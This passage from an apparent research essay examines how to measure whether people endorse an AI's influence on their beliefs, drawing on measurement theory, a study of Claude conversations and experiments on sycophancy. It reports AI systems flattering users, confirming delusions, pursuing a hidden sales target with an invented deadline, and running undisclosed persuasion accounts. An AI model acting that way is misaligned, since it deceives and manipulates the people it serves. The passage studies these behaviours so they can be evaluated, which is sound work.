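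To detect this, Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations, a design called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Two measures of courtesy that use different methods should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of honesty, ideally even when the courtesy and honesty measures share a method. Campbell and Fiske found that published data rarely met these conditions. Researchers still use the design, and Marsh et al. have extended it with latent correlations, which estimate how closely the underlying traits are related after allowing for measurement error.

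In a study of endorsement, the two "traits" could be approval of the belief and approval of the process. If people's questionnaire answers about the belief matched their questionnaire answers about the process better than they matched their interview answers about the belief, the questionnaire would mostly be measuring whether people liked the chatbot.

Low reliability can hide agreement. If the errors in two measures are independent, the correlation that researchers observe is

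$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}$$

where $\text{rel}$ is the correlation each measure would have with a repeat of itself if nothing had changed. Suppose people's approval after a debrief and their approval a month later really correlate at 0.8, but each survey asks one question with a reliability of 0.5. The researchers will observe a correlation of 0.40 and may conclude that many people changed their minds. If they average four equally good questions in each survey, the reliability rises to 0.8 and the observed correlation to 0.64, although people's attitudes are the same as before.

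The formula also shows how much of the disagreement between measures noise can explain. In the 1934 data, the word-association measure of courtesy had a reliability of only 0.28, compared with 0.82 for the peer ratings. Correcting for this raises the correlation between them from 0.13 to about 0.27, so the two methods still disagreed a great deal. Errors that two measures share raise the correlation instead of lowering it. If people try to please the researcher in both surveys, their answers will be more closely related than their attitudes are.

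No published study seems to have measured all six endorsement proxies in the same people. Smith and colleagues came fairly close by measuring each person's beliefs and opinion of the advice. But they mainly compared group averages, which can't show whether the people whose beliefs changed most also thought most highly of the advice.

The researchers did compare belief shifts with what the 238 people who saw live warnings typed to the chatbot. About 40% of messages contained no resistance, and people who sent more of these tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28). People who argued more with its claims moved slightly less far (−0.13). But people who challenged its motives more often didn't reliably move less (−0.08). Fewer than one message in 20 challenged its motives, so the researchers could easily have missed a weak relationship. Still, the result fits the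 idea that people can object to a process without rejecting the belief it produces.

### Approval, regret and outside judgment in everyday use

*Who's in Charge?* compares other proxies using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

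Transcripts rarely reveal a user's values, so the researchers measured disempowerment *potential*. A conversation has this potential if the AI could distort the user's view of reality, or if the user leaves moral judgments or value-laden decisions to it. Doctors have a similar potential because patients depend on them for treatment and for an understanding of their own health. Whether a patient is actually disempowered depends on how the doctor behaves.

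One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic would count as mild, and confirming a delusion as severe. In a test on 50 other conversations, Opus chose the same level as a human labeller 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy, because a model that always answered "mild" would do so on every conversation the human didn't label "severe".

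The most common kind of severe potential, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The researchers studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, as did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but this is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the regret that users expressed.

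The researchers also had a model summarise groups of similar conversations. In one group of about 50, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and other falsehoods, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most still held these beliefs and expressed no regret. In another group of about 50, users had sent love interests, relatives or former partners messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately and felt that the words weren't their own.

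These users may have received different feedback after their conversations. Someone who sends a message may get an angry reply or be blocked, but someone who believes that their neighbours are watching them may never get such clear feedback, and can treat every odd noise as more proof. Regret therefore depends partly on whether the consequences are visible. Approval is also weak evidence here, because these users were judging the conversation by beliefs it had helped to strengthen.

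Outside judgment has different weaknesses. If Claude tells a user that her partner is abusive, someone reading the transcript may not be able to tell whether he is. The reader also may not be able to tell whether she has lost confidence in her own judgment or has sensibly decided to get help with a hard decision. The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer.

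Each transcript also covers only one conversation. A user who followed the AI's advice and regretted it a week later may never have told the AI, and someone who appeared to adopt a conspiracy theory may already have believed it for years. The researchers think they probably undercounted actual disempowerment, but mistaking old beliefs for new ones could lead to overcounting.

### Advice that takes the user's side

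Experiments can test whether an AI's behaviour causes people to rate a conversation highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them excessively. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. The disputes came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person in the participant's position to be in the wrong. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot.

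In the third experiment, people who talked to the supportive chatbot felt more in the right than those who talked to the critical one (by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale). They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (by 0.49 points). Yet across the three experiments, people rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also more willing to return to the supportive AI, and often described it as objective, fair or honest.

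People's opinion of an adviser was also a poor guide to its influence. In one experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the reply and told others that a person had. Participants rated the reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them about as much either way.

People generally like to hear that they are right, but the Reddit users who judged the original disputes had no such reason to side with the poster. The supportive replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. However, no outsider judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference could come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty about reasonable behaviour.

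The participants rated the replies without learning that the researchers had told the AI to take their side. If they had known, some might have withdrawn their approval, while others might have said they wanted support. Even if everyone had approved, the other people in these conflicts might still have missed out on an apology, because endorsement can show whether an influence is acceptable to the person influenced but not whether it is fair to anyone else.

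### Where measures conflict

The table shows conflicts between pairs of measures. A "first rating" is one people gave before they learned about any hidden aim or saw the consequences.

| Measures in conflict | Evidence | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| First rating and delayed re-evaluation | Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that trust fell in 32 of 71 conversations that people rated twice | People checked or used the advice |
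| First rating and outside judgment | Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred replies defending conduct that a crowd had condemned | People like to hear that they are right |
| First rating and truth | Costello and colleagues found that people rated a misleading AI's arguments above those of an AI arguing against conspiracies | People can't check most claims during a conversation |
| First rating and informed judgment | Hewitt and colleagues found that people liked some models more than others, though all compared similarly with deliberative polls | Ratings partly reflect style |
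| User's rating and an outsider's guess at it | Ferreira and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 | Outsiders don't know what the user wanted, and single ratings are noisy |
| Prior consent and judgment after disclosure | Reddit users who had invited arguments were angry about undisclosed AI accounts | They had agreed to persuasion, but not to deception |
| Judgment after a debrief and truth | Students in the 1975 experiment still believed what invented scores had suggested | They had found other explanations for the scores |
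| Lack of regret and truth | *Who's in Charge?* describes users who kept false beliefs and showed no regret | They saw no consequences that exposed the error |

Several of these conflicts involve first ratings, so they may show only that satisfaction is a poor proxy. Only the last three rows compare the six proxies more directly, but their evidence is indirect. For example, the Reddit users who complained may not have been the ones who posted opinions and invited arguments.

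### Noise or a real disagreement?

Campbell and Fiske offer three reasons two measures might disagree: neither measures the trait well, one measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. All three could apply to endorsement.

Researchers can test for noise by asking more questions. If two surveys disagree because each relies on one vague question, they should agree better when each uses four. Differences in information are also fairly easy to test for. If outsiders call the chatbot manipulative because they have seen the company's instruction and Ruth hasn't, researchers can show it to her and ask her again. They should also check that both measures concern the belief or both concern the process.

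When a conflict remains, researchers can show it to the person. They might tell Ruth that she objected to the hidden instruction just after the debrief but not a month later, and ask her why. She might say that she misread the first question, that she was angry at the time, or that she has since decided all financial advisers are selling something. Only the first answer describes a measurement error. Her explanation could be wrong, so researchers should treat it as one more piece of evidence.

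Some conflicts are about what endorsement means. After months of steering, one version of Ruth knows everything the company did and approves. On Frankfurt's account, her approval makes the change her own, while on Mele's it may not, because of how the company produced the change. Even a perfectly reliable survey wouldn't settle which account is right. Researchers should say which one they are using and report how the result would differ under another.

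### Four ways to combine the proxies

Suppose researchers had the following results for Ruth, who rated her belief at 37 before the conversation and 52 after it.

| Proxy | The belief | The process |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment after a debrief | She lowers her rating to 46 | She objects to the hidden instruction |
| Delayed re-evaluation | A month later, her rating is 48 | She no longer minds much |
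| Hypothetical prior consent | Not measured | She would have accepted a labelled advert, but not a hidden sales target or an invented deadline |
| Informed counterfactual judgment | Similar savers average 45 after a balanced briefing | Not measured |
| Third-party assessment | Not measured | Assessors find the invented deadline and call it unacceptable |
| Truth of the belief | The figures on returns are right, but "beneficial" partly depends on her preferences | Not measured, though the deadline was false |

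**One rule is to require every proxy to approve.** Ruth's case fails this test. If the six proxies' errors are independent and each proxy passes 30% of the changes that people don't endorse, fewer than one in 1,000 of those changes will pass all six. But if each proxy passes 90% of the changes that people do endorse, only 53% of those will pass all six. The errors probably aren't independent, because a chatbot that changes Ruth's standards could affect both her debrief answers and her later ones.

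**One proxy could veto the rest.** Researchers would have to choose which one, because giving every proxy a veto is the same as requiring all of them to approve. The best candidates are proxies that the AI can't easily influence, such as standards that people recorded beforehand. Ruth's earlier objection to hidden sales targets would then block approval of the process, even though she minds less now. But this rule would also let Diana's refusal when she was tired block the exercise she would later appreciate. A narrower veto, covering only deception that the person hadn't agreed to, would still block approval in Ruth's case but wouldn't stop Diana's trainer if the trainer was honest.

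**Weight each proxy by its reliability.** This works best for numbers on the same scale, such as the three estimates of the belief rating that Ruth would endorse (46, 48 and 45). A standard method is to give each estimate $x_i$ a weight that depends on its typical error $\sigma_i$:

$$\text{combined estimate} = \frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

Suppose Ruth's own ratings have a typical error of 6 points, while the average for informed savers is accurate to within about 1 point. The formula then gives that average 95% of the weight and returns 45.1. But an accurate average can still be a poor estimate for one saver. If informed savers typically differ from the average by 20 points, its error as an estimate for Ruth is about 20 points, so it should get only 4% of the weight. The combined estimate is then 46.9.

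This rule would also give Ruth's approval more weight if a chatbot had changed her standards so thoroughly that she gave the same answer every time.

**Choose by the cost of each mistake.** Let $p$ be the probability that Ruth endorses the influence, judging by all the evidence. Let $A$ be the cost of allowing an influence she doesn't endorse, and $B$ the cost of blocking one that she does. Allowing it has the lower expected cost if

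$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

If steering Ruth into a risky fund without her endorsement would be nine times as bad as wrongly blocking the advice, the company needs to be more than 90% sure of her endorsement before allowing the advice. For a suggestion to compare two savings accounts, the two mistakes might be equally bad, and 50% would be enough. The same reasoning supports acting on weak evidence when the action would do little harm if mistaken, so the company should send Ruth a correction if even one proxy suggests that she was misled.

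This last rule is the most useful for decisions because it makes people state which mistake they fear more. It also needs a safeguard, since a company would be tempted to set $A$ too low, and $p$ is hard to estimate from proxies whose errors overlap. An outside body could set the costs and keep a veto for deception. For research, reporting the results for the belief and the process separately is better, because a single score would hide that Ruth kept most of the belief but objected to how she got it.

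### A study that compares all six

Researchers could collect every proxy from the same people, using a fictional fund and small bonus payments so that nobody risks their savings:

1. Two weeks before the conversation, participants rate the belief and explain their rating. They also judge ten short descriptions of how an adviser might behave, two of which match what the chatbot will do. A random third skip the descriptions, to show whether answering them changes later results.
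2. Participants talk to a chatbot with a hidden sales target, one that openly makes an accurate case for the same view, or one that discusses travel. They rate the belief again and take a short quiz on the facts.
3. People with no stake in the chatbot write and deliver the debrief. Participants then judge the belief, the process and their planned action, answering four questions about each.
4. A month later, participants answer the same questions. They then study a balanced briefing and rate the belief once more, which gives each person an informed judgment of their own.
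5. Two separate panels read the transcripts. They judge the chatbot's conduct and predict what each participant said after the debrief.
6. Fact-checkers assess the chatbot's claims, and researchers use the quiz to see whether participants ended up closer to the truth.

The researchers could then build a matrix with approval of the belief and approval of the process as the two traits, and correct the correlations for reliability. They would need about 1,300 people in the hidden-target group alone to estimate a correlation of 0.3 to within 0.05. With 100 people, the margin of error would be about 0.18. Some correlations would be hard to interpret because a month of surveys could make people unusually consistent or suspicious.

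The most useful comparison would be between the standards people recorded two weeks before the conversation and their post-debrief approval of the process. If the two were closely related, a short debrief survey might be enough for routine checks. If they were only weakly related even after correction, a company couldn't rely on either one alone to claim that its customers endorse what its chatbot does.
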